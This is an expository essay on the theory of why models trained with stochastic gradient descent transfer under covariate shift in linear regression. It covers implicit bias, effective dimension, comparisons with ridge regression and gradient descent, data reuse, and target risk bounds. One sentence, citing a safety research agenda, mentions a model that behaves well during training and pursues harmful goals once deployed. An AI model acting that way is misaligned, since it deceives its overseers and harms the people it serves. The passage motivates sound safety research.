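# Why models pretrained with SGD might transfer to shifted target distributions: the theory and its limits

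## The question and the concepts it needs

Developers train a machine-learning model on one collection of data and then use it on another. Transfer is the extent to which what the model learned carries over to the new data. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), processes the training examples one at a time or in small batches. After each example or batch, it changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error just made. Developers train large language models with SGD or a close variant on a vast body of text, and the models often do well on tasks that look little like most of that text.

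SGD does not use any information about later tasks, so the pretrained models' success on them needs explaining. Motivated by this puzzle, *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines for which distribution shifts SGD is the best available method. Its results are for linear regression, a far simpler model than any language model.

One reason to study a simple model is that evidence from language models is hard to interpret. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models practised on English mathematics problems while a teacher model guided their answers. Their accuracy also rose on Chinese problems and on long problems that chain several short ones together, a structure absent from the training data. But the students had very probably seen Chinese mathematics in earlier training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges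 that it is hard to say what lies outside the training distribution of a model that has read so much. Its experiments therefore begin with a small model trained from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, and then add typos to the test inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. In linear regression, the theorist specifies both the pretraining and target distributions, so this doubt does not arise.

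### Source, target and covariate shift

A model is trained on the source distribution and later evaluated on the target distribution. Under covariate shift, the inputs (covariates) follow different distributions in source and target, but the relation of output to input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then do so in cartoons, which look very different but are labeled by the same rule.

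*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) mentions programs that judge whether a document expresses a positive or negative opinion. Labelled examples exist for only a few genres, and users want to apply the programs to others. Vocabulary differs between genres, but what makes a remark favourable is largely stable.

The condition can fail. Another of their examples is a spam filter trained on current users' mail and then given to a new user. This is covariate shift only if the new user agrees with the others about what spam is. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, study the case with no target labels and point out that no statistical test can verify the condition there.

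### Linear regression and the cost of an error

In linear regression, the input is a vector x, the model is a vector w of weights, and the prediction is the weighted sum wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . The error on an example with label y is ½(y − wᵀx)². Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, assume that a single weight vector w*, the shared best predictor, minimises the expected error on source and target alike.

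Two matrices describe how the inputs vary. The source covariance matrix S is the average of xxᵀ over source inputs, and the target covariance matrix T is the same average over target inputs. These are covariances in the strict sense when the inputs average to zero. The eigenvectors of S, called source directions here, are perpendicular directions along which the source inputs are uncorrelated. The source inputs have variance λ_i along the i-th direction, with the largest variance first. In photographs, a high-variance direction might be overall brightness, and low-variance directions might be fine detail. The target inputs have variance t_i along the i-th source direction, which can be very different from λ_i.

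Excess risk is the expected error on the target beyond that of the best predictor:

½(w − w*)ᵀT(w − w*)

If the target inputs are also uncorrelated along the source directions, the excess risk on the target is ½(t₁e₁² + t₂e₂² + …), where e_i is the gap between w and w* along direction i and t_i is the target's variance along that direction. An error in a weight therefore raises the target risk in proportion to the target's variance along its direction. On the source, the same gaps give an excess risk of ½(λ₁e₁² + λ₂e₂² + …), where λ_i is the source's variance along direction i.

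Suppose the source has variances 1 and 0.01 along two directions, w* is (1, 1), and training has found the first weight exactly but left the second at zero. The excess error on the source is ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005. On a target with the two variances swapped, it is ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5, a hundred times as much, although the model and the relation between input and output are unchanged. Low error on the source therefore does not guarantee low error on the target. The target error also depends on which directions the remaining error lies along, and that depends on how the model learned.

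### SGD and what the data leave open

For linear regression, one step of SGD on an example (x, y) is

w ← w − γ(wᵀx − y)x

where γ, the step size, sets how far the weights move. Each step moves the weights along the input vector just read. Theorists usually let w start at zero. Bias error is the part of the excess risk that remains because training has not yet carried the weights from this starting point to w*. Variance error comes from noise in the labels, which each step partly fits along with the signal. Larger steps tend to reduce bias error and to let in more noise.

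Pretraining is a long run of SGD on n source examples. Fine-tuning is a second run that starts from the pretrained weights and uses m target examples. Wu and colleagues analyse both stages when m is zero or much smaller than n. When m = 0, performance on the target depends entirely on the pretrained weights.

The training data alone do not determine the parameters that pretraining produces. An overparameterised model has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so many different parameter settings fit the data equally well. For example, suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, x = (2, 1) with label y = 5. The weights (2, 1), (0, 5) and (2.5, 0) all predict 5 exactly, but for a new input (0, 1) they predict 1, 5 and 0 respectively.

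Gradient descent from zero reaches one of these exact fits, (2, 1), because it can move the weights only along the direction of the single input, which is also (2, 1). This is the exact fit closest to the starting point. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that gradient methods for linear regression end at the closest fit in general. A training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit equally well, without any explicit penalty. Theorists suspect that implicit bias is a main reason why large neural networks predict well on new data, since most parameter settings that fit the training data do not.

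This belief is still largely unproven for networks of practical size. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues observe in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) that rigorous analysis generally covers simple cases, such as shallow or linear networks, or training that uses the whole data set at every step.

Safety researchers care about this question because, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its research agenda *Learning Theory*, training data determine a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain. The inductive biases of the algorithm, the architecture and the rest of the training set-up determine what the model does on other inputs. In the worst case the agenda describes, a model behaves as its developers wish throughout training and pursues harmful goals once deployed.

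### Why bounds based on divergence are not enough

An older body of theory also relates source error to target error, and it does so without any reference to the training algorithm. For a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, Ben-David and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error + sampling term

The divergence measures how much the source and target distributions differ in ways the classifiers in the class can detect. Any two classifiers in the class have some probability of disagreeing on a source input and some probability of disagreeing on a target input. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs. The joint error is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the class achieves. If it is large, no classifier in the class does well on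 both domains, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce one that does well on the target.

The bound allows the labelling rule to differ between the domains, and anyone with unlabelled inputs from both can estimate the divergence, essentially by training a classifier to tell them apart. However, collecting more unlabelled data shrinks only the sampling term. More labelled source data can reduce the source error, but the divergence is a fixed property of the two distributions, so the bound stays above half the divergence however much data there is. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), results of this kind inevitably contain a source error, a divergence and a term that nobody can estimate.

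Transfer can succeed even when the divergence is large. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) describes source inputs spread evenly through a cube and target inputs spread over a flat slice of it. The slice divides the cube in two, and the smaller part, including the slice, contains all of the target inputs and at most half of the source inputs. For linear classifiers the divergence term is then at least ½, so the bound cannot guarantee better accuracy than random guessing. But with enough source data, every point of the slice has source examples close to it. If the probability of each label varies smoothly across inputs, a classifier that uses the nearest source examples will learn the target too.

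This fails in the opposite direction, from slice to cube, because most of the cube has no examples nearby. Kpotufe and Martinet note that the usual divergences have the same value in both directions, so they cannot reflect this asymmetry.

Such bounds are loose when researchers compute them for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson tabulate 25 published bounds, of which 22 add the divergence to the sampling terms, and find that none of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound. They then evaluated four bounds on networks that classify digits and X-ray images, under conditions chosen to be favourable. All four were vacuous at first, meaning that they guaranteed nothing. Much of the looseness came from the sampling terms, especially where these interact with the measure of shift. Some of the bounds became tight once they included information about where SGD goes. To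 get it, the researchers ran SGD for one pass over part of the training data and measured how far the final network lay from the result.

A bound of Ben-David's type holds for every classifier in the class at once, so two algorithms that reach the same source error get the same guarantee, even if their remaining errors lie along different directions. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that even without any shift, the excess risk of SGD is larger than that of full-batch gradient descent by a power of the sample size on some regression problems, and smaller by such a factor on others. A theory of why SGD transfers has to take into account S, T, the amount of data and the step size.

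### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a model pretrained with SGD to transfer comes down to these steps:

1. Source and target share a best predictor. This holds whenever the average label for a given input is a linear function of the input. Covariate shift alone does not guarantee it. If y = x², the best line through the origin has a slope of about 1 for inputs near 1 and about 2 for inputs near 2, although the relation is the same everywhere. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption on the ground that overparameterised models are expressive enough to contain the true relation. It fails if the model relies on a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the source and stops doing so in the target.

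2. SGD learns the strong source directions first. Inputs that vary widely along a direction produce large corrections along it, and inputs that barely vary produce small ones. Liu and colleagues describe SGD as working "greedily" through the source directions in descending order of variance. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives the same split for linear regression: training fits a number of leading directions and leaves the trailing ones essentially untouched.

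3. The target's variance lies mostly along those directions. In other words, the overlap between target and source is high. Nothing about SGD can bring this about. It is a fact about the two distributions, true or false case by case, and in the example with swapped variances it is false.

4. What SGD leaves unlearned therefore costs little on the target. The excess-risk formula multiplies each squared gap by t_i, and t_i is small along the directions that SGD neglected.

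The last step also requires the gap to be moderate, because a large gap can add substantial loss even when t_i is small. With t_i = 0.01, a missing weight of 1 adds 0.005 to the loss, and a missing weight of 10 adds 0.5. Liu and colleagues exclude gaps that are too large by confining w* to an ellipsoid, a bounded region that limits how much the best predictor can depend on each direction.

The four steps also concern only bias error. Label noise leaves even the well-learned weights slightly wrong, and these small inaccuracies increase the error more on the target than on the source along learned directions where the target varies more.

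## How SGD fits a linear model one direction at a time

A few lines of algebra show why SGD learns the strong source directions first. Write the label as y = w*ᵀx + ε, where ε is label noise. Subtracting w* from both sides of the SGD update gives

w_new − w* = (I − γxxᵀ)(w − w*) + γεx

where I is the identity matrix. If SGD has not used this example before, the example is independent of the current weights. Over source examples, xxᵀ then averages to S, and εx averages to zero because w* minimises the expected error. Each step therefore multiplies the average gap between w and w* by I − γS.

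Along source direction i, multiplying by S is the same as multiplying by λ_i. The equation splits into a separate one for each direction:

average gap after n steps = (1 − γλ_i)ⁿ × initial gap

When γλ_i is small, (1 − γλ_i)ⁿ is close to e^(−γλ_i n), so a direction with a tenth of the variance needs about ten times as many steps to shrink the error by the same factor.

### Three directions without noise

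Suppose the source has a strong direction with variance 1, a middle one with variance 0.1 and a weak one with variance 0.01. The best predictor is w* = (1, 1, 1), the labels contain no noise, and SGD starts at zero with step size 0.5.

| Direction | Source variance | Factor per step | Gap left after 100 steps | Steps to remove 99% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 0.5 | practically none | 7 |
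| Middle | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.6% | 90 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.995 | 61% | 919 |

After 100 steps, nearly all the remaining error comes from the weak direction. Its squared gap is about 0.37, which adds 0.01 × 0.37 ≈ 0.004 to the source error (before the factor ½). The source error was 1.11 at the start, so training has removed 99.7% of it. On a target with variance 1 along the weak direction, the same gap adds about 0.37 to the target error.

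Larger steps help only up to a point, because all directions share the same step size. With γ = 3, the factor for the strong direction would be −2, so its gap would double in size at every step.

These figures describe the average weights, and individual runs scatter around the average even without label noise. Until SGD learns the weak direction, that direction's contribution to the label disturbs the steps along the other directions much as noise would. Guarantees that cover this scatter need smaller steps. For Gaussian inputs, *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) requires γ to be below 1 divided by three times the total source variance. In this example the limit is 0.30.

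### What label noise adds

If the noise has variance σ², each step also moves the weight along direction i by a random amount with variance γ²λ_iσ². Later steps shrink this disturbance at the same rate as they shrink the gap. Along a direction that SGD has already learned, the new noise balances the shrinkage, so the weight's variance stays at about γσ²/2.

In the example with σ² = 1, if we replace xxᵀ with its average, the weak weight has a noise variance of about 0.16 after 100 steps. Adding the squared gap of 0.37 gives an expected squared error of 0.53. After 1,000 steps, the gap is almost zero and the noise variance has risen to 0.25, so the longer run reduces the total error to 0.25. With σ² = 4, however, the total is about 1.0 after both 100 and 1,000 steps, which is no better than leaving the weight at zero.

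Taking more steps, like taking larger ones, helps SGD fit weaker directions but also adds more noise along them. Combining more data with smaller steps can reduce the noise while fitting the weak direction equally well. With 1,000 steps of size 0.05, γn is still 50, so 61% of the weak direction's gap remains as before, but the noise variance falls from 0.16 to 0.016 (at σ² = 1).

### Effective dimension

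How much SGD has learned along direction i depends mainly on how λ_i compares with 1/(γn). The gap has almost disappeared when λ_i is well above 1/(γn), while the weight has hardly moved when λ_i is well below it.

Zou and colleagues turn this into a bound for SGD with a constant step size whose output is the average of all the weights along the way. Up to constants, the part of the error due to label noise is σ²D/n, where

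D = k + (γn)² × (sum of λ_i² over the remaining directions)

and k is the number of directions with λ_i of at least 1/(γn). D is the effective dimension. Each learned direction counts as one, and each unlearned direction counts as a fraction. In the example, the threshold is 1/50 = 0.02, so the strong and middle directions count fully and the weak one counts (50 × 0.01)² = 0.25. The effective dimension is 2.25.

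In classical regression with d weights and plenty of data, the corresponding error is about σ²d/n, but that formula is useless when d exceeds n. The formula for SGD has D in place of d, so SGD can predict well even with infinitely many weights if the variances fall off quickly enough. For example, if λ_i = 1/i² and γ = 0.1, then with 100,000 examples, 100 directions are above the threshold and D is about 133. With ten million examples, 1,000 directions are above it, so SGD learns ten times as many directions from a hundred times as much data.

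For this spectrum, the excess risk on the source falls at least as fast as 1/√n, up to constants, if w* has bounded length. If the variances instead fall as e^(−i), the rate is (log n)/n. Zou and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to constants when the noise is Gaussian and independent of the inputs, so the neglect of weak directions is a property of SGD rather than a result of a loose bound.

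### Decaying step sizes

In practice, developers usually keep the final weights rather than an average, and reduce the step size during training. Large early steps close most of the gap. Smaller later steps reduce the scatter, which is roughly proportional to γ along learned directions.

*Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) analyses a schedule that halves the step size at regular intervals. If each interval lasts n/log₂n steps, all the steps add up to less than 2n/log₂n steps of the initial size, or about 100,000 for a million examples. The schedule therefore raises the threshold for learning a direction by a logarithmic factor, from about 1/(γn) to about (log n)/(γn).

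They also compare halving with schedules in which the step size falls as a power of the step number. When the step sizes add up to the same total, the power schedule never has a better noise term than halving on any problem. Earlier work compared only the worst cases, so it was still possible that a power schedule was better on some problems. Wu and colleagues' analysis of pretraining and fine-tuning uses the halving schedule in both stages.

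### SGD as an implicit preconditioner

Starting from zero, SGD's average weight along direction i after n steps is

[1 − (1 − γλ_i)ⁿ] × w_i*

where w_i* is the best predictor's weight along that direction. In the example, the factors in square brackets are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.39.

Such factors make sense when the data are noisy. Take the average of yx over the training examples and multiply it by the inverse of S. The result equals w* on average, but label noise gives its weight along direction i a variance of σ²/(nλ_i), which is large for weak directions. A preconditioner can reduce this noise by multiplying each estimated weight by a factor a_i. The expected squared error of the weight, counting label noise only, is then

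(1 − a_i)²(w_i*)² + a_i²σ²/(nλ_i)

For the weak direction with n = 100 and σ² = 1, the noise variance σ²/(nλ_i) is 1. Factors of 0 and 1 both give an error of 1, and the best factor, ½, gives 0.5. SGD's factor of 0.39 gives about 0.52, although it wasn't tuned to minimize the error. With less noise or a larger w_i*, 0.39 would be further from the best factor.

Liu and colleagues describe SGD with decaying steps as a preconditioner that equals 1 on source directions above a threshold and 0 on the rest. Their threshold is higher than 1/(γn) by a constant factor and two logarithmic factors. Their analysis treats the weights on directions below the threshold as staying close to zero.

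The factors depend on S, the step size and the amount of data. Unlike the optimal preconditioner for a known shift, they do not depend on T.

### Ridge regression and early stopping

Ridge regression shrinks the weights explicitly by minimising the average squared error on the training data plus μ times the squared length of w, where the user chooses the penalty μ. With plenty of data, its factor along direction i is λ_i/(λ_i + μ). For μ = 1/(γn) = 0.02, the factors in the example are 0.98, 0.83 and 0.33.

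SGD and ridge regression then have the same threshold, but SGD separates strong from weak directions more sharply. Along the middle direction, ridge regression leaves 17% of the gap and SGD leaves 0.6%. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu and colleagues) points out that SGD's bias along strong directions decays exponentially, while ridge regression's decays only polynomially. The advantage of ridge regression is that its user can make μ as small as they like. SGD cannot reach arbitrarily weak directions, because a single pass limits n and stability limits γ.

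*The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares how many examples SGD and ridge regression need to reach the same source error. The inputs are Gaussian, and SGD uses a tuned, constant step size and averages the weights from the second half of its steps. On a broad class of problems, SGD matches the best ridge regression up to constant factors if it has (log n)² times as many examples, where n is the number ridge regression uses. This result requires that the i-th largest variance falls no faster than 1/i, that the signal and the noise are of similar size, and that the number of directions is at most proportional to n.

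On some problems, ridge regression needs almost the square of the number of examples that SGD needs. In one of these, the label depends only on the strongest direction in the data, not on the long tail of weaker ones. Ridge regression with a small penalty fits noise along the weaker directions, but increasing the penalty to prevent this also shrinks the one weight that matters. SGD can learn that weight almost completely, and its small steps keep it from fitting much of the noise.

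But SGD can also do much worse than ridge regression. Zou and colleagues give an example with two directions, whose variances are 1 and 0.0001, and w* = (0, 10,000), so the signal lies entirely along the weak direction. After 1,000 examples, ridge regression with no penalty has an error on the order of σ²/1,000. SGD needs at least on the order of 10,000 examples to learn the second weight, because the gradient along that direction is very small.

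Their simulations with 200 directions show the same dependence on w*. SGD needed far fewer examples than ridge regression when w* lay mainly along the strongest directions. When w* had equal weights along all directions, SGD needed more examples than ridge regression, but only by a nearly constant factor.

This dependence matters for transfer too, since w* determines how large a gap SGD leaves along each direction that it neglects.

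Early stopping is another implicit way to shrink weak directions. Full-batch gradient descent uses the average gradient over the whole training set at each step. If we stop it after t steps, 1/(γt) acts like the ridge penalty. As Wu and colleagues recount in *Risk Comparisons*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani proved in 2019 that early-stopped gradient descent has at most 1.69 times the excess risk of ridge regression when w* is equally likely to point in any direction. Wu and colleagues remove the restriction on w*, but their constant can be larger than 1.69. On some problems, gradient descent's excess risk is smaller than ridge regression's by a power of n.

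SGD can also have lower error than gradient descent. Wu and colleagues construct problems with one useful direction of variance n^(−0.9) and at least n² useless directions that share a total variance of about 1. Because gradient descent keeps reusing the same n examples, it can fit part of the signal using accidental patterns along the useless directions. This has the same effect as a ridge penalty of about 1/n, which no choice of stopping time can remove. The penalty leaves a share of about n^(−0.1) of the useful weight unlearned, which gives an error of order n^(−0.2). SGD uses each example only once and reaches an error of order (log n)/n. The bounds can be loose by constant factors, so the comparison is about how fast the errors shrink as n becomes very large.

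The construction needs a long, flat tail of variances. When the variances fall quickly and without abrupt drops, as with 1/i² or e^(−i), gradient descent stopped at the right time is never worse than SGD by more than a constant factor. It can be much better when w* puts a lot of weight on weak directions. In one class of problems with λ_i = 1/i², where w* is less concentrated on strong directions than SGD needs for the optimal rate, the worst-case error of gradient descent falls as n^(−0.29) and that of SGD as n^(−0.2). To reduce this error tenfold, gradient descent needs about 3,000 times as much data and SGD needs 100,000 times as much.

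### One pass and many passes

Discussions of SGD's implicit bias often confuse a single pass over fresh data with repeated passes until the training error is zero.

In a single pass, every example is new when SGD reaches it, so the (1 − γλ_i) calculation applies. Training ends before SGD has fully fit the weak directions, and it does not in general fit the examples exactly, though it can fit part of their noise. In simulations with 2,000 directions, *Benign Overfitting* (Zou et al.) found that a single pass could bring the training error below the noise level. The test error was then low for one spectrum of variances and high for another.

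When SGD makes repeated passes over the data, the weights already depend on the examples it reuses, so the average over fresh data no longer describes its steps. The covariance matrix of the training sample replaces S. Gradient descent shrinks the training error along every direction in which the sample varies, until none is left. If the model is overparameterised and starts from zero, it ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest weights. Repeated passes of SGD have the same limit. By then, the slow learning of weak directions no longer protects against noise, because training has had time to fit them too. Only directions absent from the training inputs keep a weight of zero.

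When λ_i = 1/i², the source error of one-pass SGD tends to zero as n grows, but with noisy labels, the minimum-norm interpolator's does not. Zou and colleagues derive this contrast from earlier work on benign overfitting. For the interpolator's error to tend to zero despite the noise, the eigenvalues must decay much more slowly, for example as 1/(i log²i), which spreads the fitted noise over very many directions.

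SGD that makes a few passes and stops lies between these extremes. Wu and colleagues note in *Risk Comparisons* that, with the best step size and stopping time, it is at least as good as both one-pass SGD and gradient descent, because it can stop after one pass or approximate gradient descent by taking very small steps over many passes. This holds if each pass uses every example once. SGD that draws examples with replacement is no better than gradient descent. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) proves that, in certain regimes, test error falls faster with several passes than with one as the number of examples grows.

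Large-scale pretraining is closer to a single pass over the data than to interpolation. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), developers trained early large language models mostly for one pass, or epoch. High-quality text has since become scarce relative to computing power, and repeating data is now common. Developers repeat high-quality data in particular, according to *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025). Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, gained from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

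Repeating data a few times is nearly as good as adding new data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained language models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on repeated and on fresh text. A token (a word or part of a word) in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four to ten epochs, depending on how many tokens the model read per parameter. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that data repeated for up to about five epochs is almost as good as fresh data, and that larger datasets can be repeated more times.

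Beyond some point, repeating the training data makes predictions on new text worse, so developers have reason to stop there. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a pool of one billion tokens did best after 20 epochs, or 32 with a training recipe adapted to repetition. A 153-million-parameter model did best after as many as 240 epochs with the adapted recipe. Even these long runs end when the loss on held-out text stops improving, not when the training loss reaches zero. They resemble early stopping after several passes, so the one-pass calculation describes them only approximately.

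In Min's experiments with repeated data, batches of 64 sequences gave a lower held-out loss than batches of 512 (2.98 against 3.12 for the larger model), probably because the noisier gradients of small batches delayed overfitting. The (1 − γλ_i) calculation leaves out this possible benefit of noise. In that calculation, the preference for strong directions comes from the average gradient, and gradient noise only adds error.

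## What training on source data alone achieves on the target

Pretraining produces the same weights whatever the target is, but how much the errors in those weights increase the target loss depends on the target. In their 2022 paper on pretraining and fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues bound this increase for a model trained on n source examples and no target examples. Their bound depends on w*, S, T, n and the step size, and it does not reduce the shift to a single number.

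### Setting and assumptions

SGD starts with all weights at zero, makes a single pass over the data using the halving schedule with initial step size γ, and returns the final weights. The number of weights can be infinite, as long as the total source variance tr S and the total target variance tr T are finite, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because of the halving, the results use an effective number of examples, n_eff = n/log n, in place of n.

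Besides the shared best predictor, the theorem requires two conditions on the data. One of them, the fourth-moment condition, limits how extreme the inputs can be. For every positive semi-definite matrix A, the average of xxᵀAxxᵀ must be at most α tr(SA) S, where α is a constant. So along any direction, the average fourth power of the input is at most α times the squared variance. Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition with α = 3. Inputs that are almost always zero along some direction but occasionally large require a much bigger α. For example, if each input marks one word of a vocabulary, α must be at least 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest word.

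The noise condition requires the average of (y − w*ᵀx)²xxᵀ to be at most σ²S. This holds if the noise variance is at most σ² at every input, so the variance may differ between inputs.

The initial step size must also be below 1/(4α tr S). (The corollary as printed has the target's total variance here, but the lemmas behind it need only the source's, since pretraining never touches target data.)

### The bound

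Up to constant factors, the bound is

target excess risk ≤ bias from the remaining gap + (U + σ²) × D/n_eff

The first term is the average gap between the weights and w* after training, weighted by T. If S and T have the same eigenvectors, this term is the sum of t_i(g_iw_i*)² over all directions, where g_i is the share of the gap in direction i that remains after training. With the halving schedule, g_i is about e^(−2γλ_i n_eff).

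D is an effective dimension that takes the target into account:

D = (sum of t_i/λ_i over learned directions) + n_eff²γ² × (sum of λ_i t_i over the rest)

A direction counts as learned if λ_i is at least 1/(γn_eff). Along a learned direction, the source data determine the weight with a noise variance of about σ²/(n_eff λ_i). Along an unlearned direction, the weight only drifts, with each of about n_eff steps adding γ²λ_iσ² to its variance, for a total of about n_eff γ²λ_iσ². The target multiplies both variances by t_i.

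U accounts for the disturbance from signal that SGD has not yet learned. It is α times a sum in which each learned direction contributes (w_i*)²/(γn_eff) and each remaining direction contributes λ_i(w_i*)². It is at most α w*ᵀSw*, which is α times the variance of the signal in the source labels.

If there is no shift, T = S and every t_i/λ_i equals 1, so D is the ordinary effective dimension with n_eff in place of n.

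### What label noise costs on the target

Suppose the source inputs are Gaussian, with a variance of 0.01 along each of 100 directions. Let n_eff be 10,000, which takes about 117,000 examples, and let γ be 0.08. The threshold for learning a direction is then 1/800 = 0.00125. The variance is above this threshold in every direction, so SGD learns all 100. Without shift, D is 100 and the noise error is about 100σ²/10,000 = 0.01σ².

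Now suppose the target has 100 times the source variance in ten of the directions and the same variance in the other 90. D rises to 90 + 10 × 100 = 1,090, and the noise error rises to about 0.11σ². Those ten directions now account for more than nine tenths of the noise error. Bringing it back to 0.01σ² takes about eleven times as much source data.

Shift can also reduce the error. If the target varies as much as the source along ten of the directions and not at all along the others, D is 10 and the noise error is 0.001σ². A bound that adds a divergence to the source error cannot show this reduction, because any difference between the distributions can only increase the bound.

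With infinitely many directions, shift can change how fast the error falls. For example, if λ_i = 1/i² and γ is constant, the noise error falls as 1/√n_eff without shift. If the target variances decay slightly more slowly, as i^(−1.5), D grows as n_eff^(3/4) and the noise error falls only as n_eff^(−1/4). Reducing the noise error tenfold then takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. Reducing γ as n grows helps in both cases. If w* has bounded length, the best choice of γ gives a total error of order n_eff^(−1/2) with the shift and n_eff^(−2/3) without it.

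### What unlearned signal costs

The table shows how a single direction's contribution to the bound depends on its source variance. The direction has a target variance of 0.01 and a weight of 1 in w*. As before, n_eff is 10,000 and γ is 0.08, and σ² is 1. The figures leave out the constants in the bound.

| Source variance | Contribution to D | Noise error | Squared gap left | Bias error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
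| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.00125 | 8 | 0.0008 | 2% | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.64 | 0.00006 | 73% | 0.007 |
| 0.00001 | 0.064 | 0.000006 | 97% | 0.01 |

The noise error is largest at the threshold. Above it, the data determine the weight more precisely, and below it, SGD hardly moves the weight at all. Even at the threshold, the contribution to D is only γn_eff t_i. Summing over all directions gives

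D/n_eff ≤ γ tr T

So the noise error is at most about σ²γ tr T no matter how badly source and target overlap, and a smaller step size γ lowers this bound.

There is no such protection against bias. In the last two rows, almost all the error comes from signal that SGD has not learned, and this error grows in proportion to the target variance. If the target variance in the fourth row were 1, the bias error would be about 0.73 and the noise error 0.006. Reducing the squared gap in that row to 1% takes about 144,000 effective examples, 14 times as many as before. A smaller step size would make this even slower.

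As long as the source varies at least a little in every direction, enough source data will remove the excess error on the target. The bound has no fixed term like the divergence in Ben-David's bound. Poor overlap between source and target increases the amount of source data needed, possibly beyond any realistic amount.

### How tight the bound is

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same remaining gap and the same D/n_eff as the upper bound. It assumes that the label noise is Gaussian and independent of the inputs, and that the inputs satisfy a reversed version of the fourth-moment condition, as Gaussian inputs do. On these problems, the errors in the table are therefore not the result of a loose upper bound. SGD does badly when the overlap is poor, though another algorithm might still do better.

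For pretraining alone, the upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors if the signal-to-noise ratio w*ᵀSw*/σ² is bounded. U is then at most a constant times σ², so it cannot change the order of the error. If the labels contain almost no noise, U can dominate σ², and the two bounds may differ by more than a constant factor. The more general theorem, which includes fine-tuning, has matching bounds if the signal-to-noise ratio is also bounded on the target and S and T commute (ST = TS).

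Commuting matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so the target stretches or shrinks the source directions without rotating them. Rotation matters mainly for the bias. Suppose two source directions each have a remaining gap of size 1, and the target varies only along the diagonal between them, with variance 2. Its variance along each source direction is 1, so summing over the two directions gives an error of 2. The true error is 4 if the gaps have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs. The formula for D needs no correction, because it uses only the target's variance along each source direction.

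The upper and lower bounds on the noise error match only up to constant factors, and those constants differ widely. In the proofs, the constant in front of σ²D/n_eff is at most about 11 in the upper bound and 1/800 in the lower one. For the shifted target with D = 1,090, the noise error could therefore be anywhere from 0.00014σ² to 1.2σ². The ratio of the two targets' noise errors is much more reliable. SGD's weights are the same in both cases, and in this example the noise is spread evenly over the 100 directions, so the shift raises the noise error exactly 10.9-fold.

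### How much source data replaces m target examples

A developer with plenty of source data may want to know how much of it would match a given amount of target data. Wu and colleagues compare two runs of SGD from zero, each with its best initial step size. One uses n source examples and the other uses m > 100 target examples. Let m_eff = m/log m, and let γ_m be the best initial step size for the target run. The target run learns the directions where t_i is at least 1/(γ_m m_eff). Let D_m be the target run's ordinary effective dimension, and let r be the largest ratio t_i/λ_i among the directions it learns.

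The theorem assumes that S and T commute, that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the inputs, and that both versions of the fourth-moment condition hold. If

n_eff ≥ 4r/(αD_m) × m_eff²

then, up to a constant factor,

excess risk after pretraining ≤ (1 + α w*ᵀSw*/σ²) × excess risk after training on the target

Both risks are measured on the target. D_m is at least 1 when m is large, so if r and the signal-to-noise ratio are bounded, on the order of m² source examples are as good as m target examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Fewer source examples are enough when D_m grows with m. For t_i = 1/i² and a constant step size, D_m grows as √m_eff, and on the order of m_eff^1.5 source examples are enough.

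The square comes from limiting the noise error. The proof sets the pretraining step size to γ = D_m/(m_eff tr T). Since D/n_eff ≤ γ tr T, the noise error is then no larger than that of the target run, up to constants, whatever S is. This step size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m_eff, so SGD needs proportionally more steps to close the gaps. Closing them as far as the target run does requires γn_eff to be at least 4r times γ_m m_eff, and substituting the small γ gives a second factor of m_eff. Directions that the target run does not learn add no requirement. The target run leaves a substantial share of the gap along them, so even if pretraining does not learn them at all, its bias there is larger by at most a constant factor.

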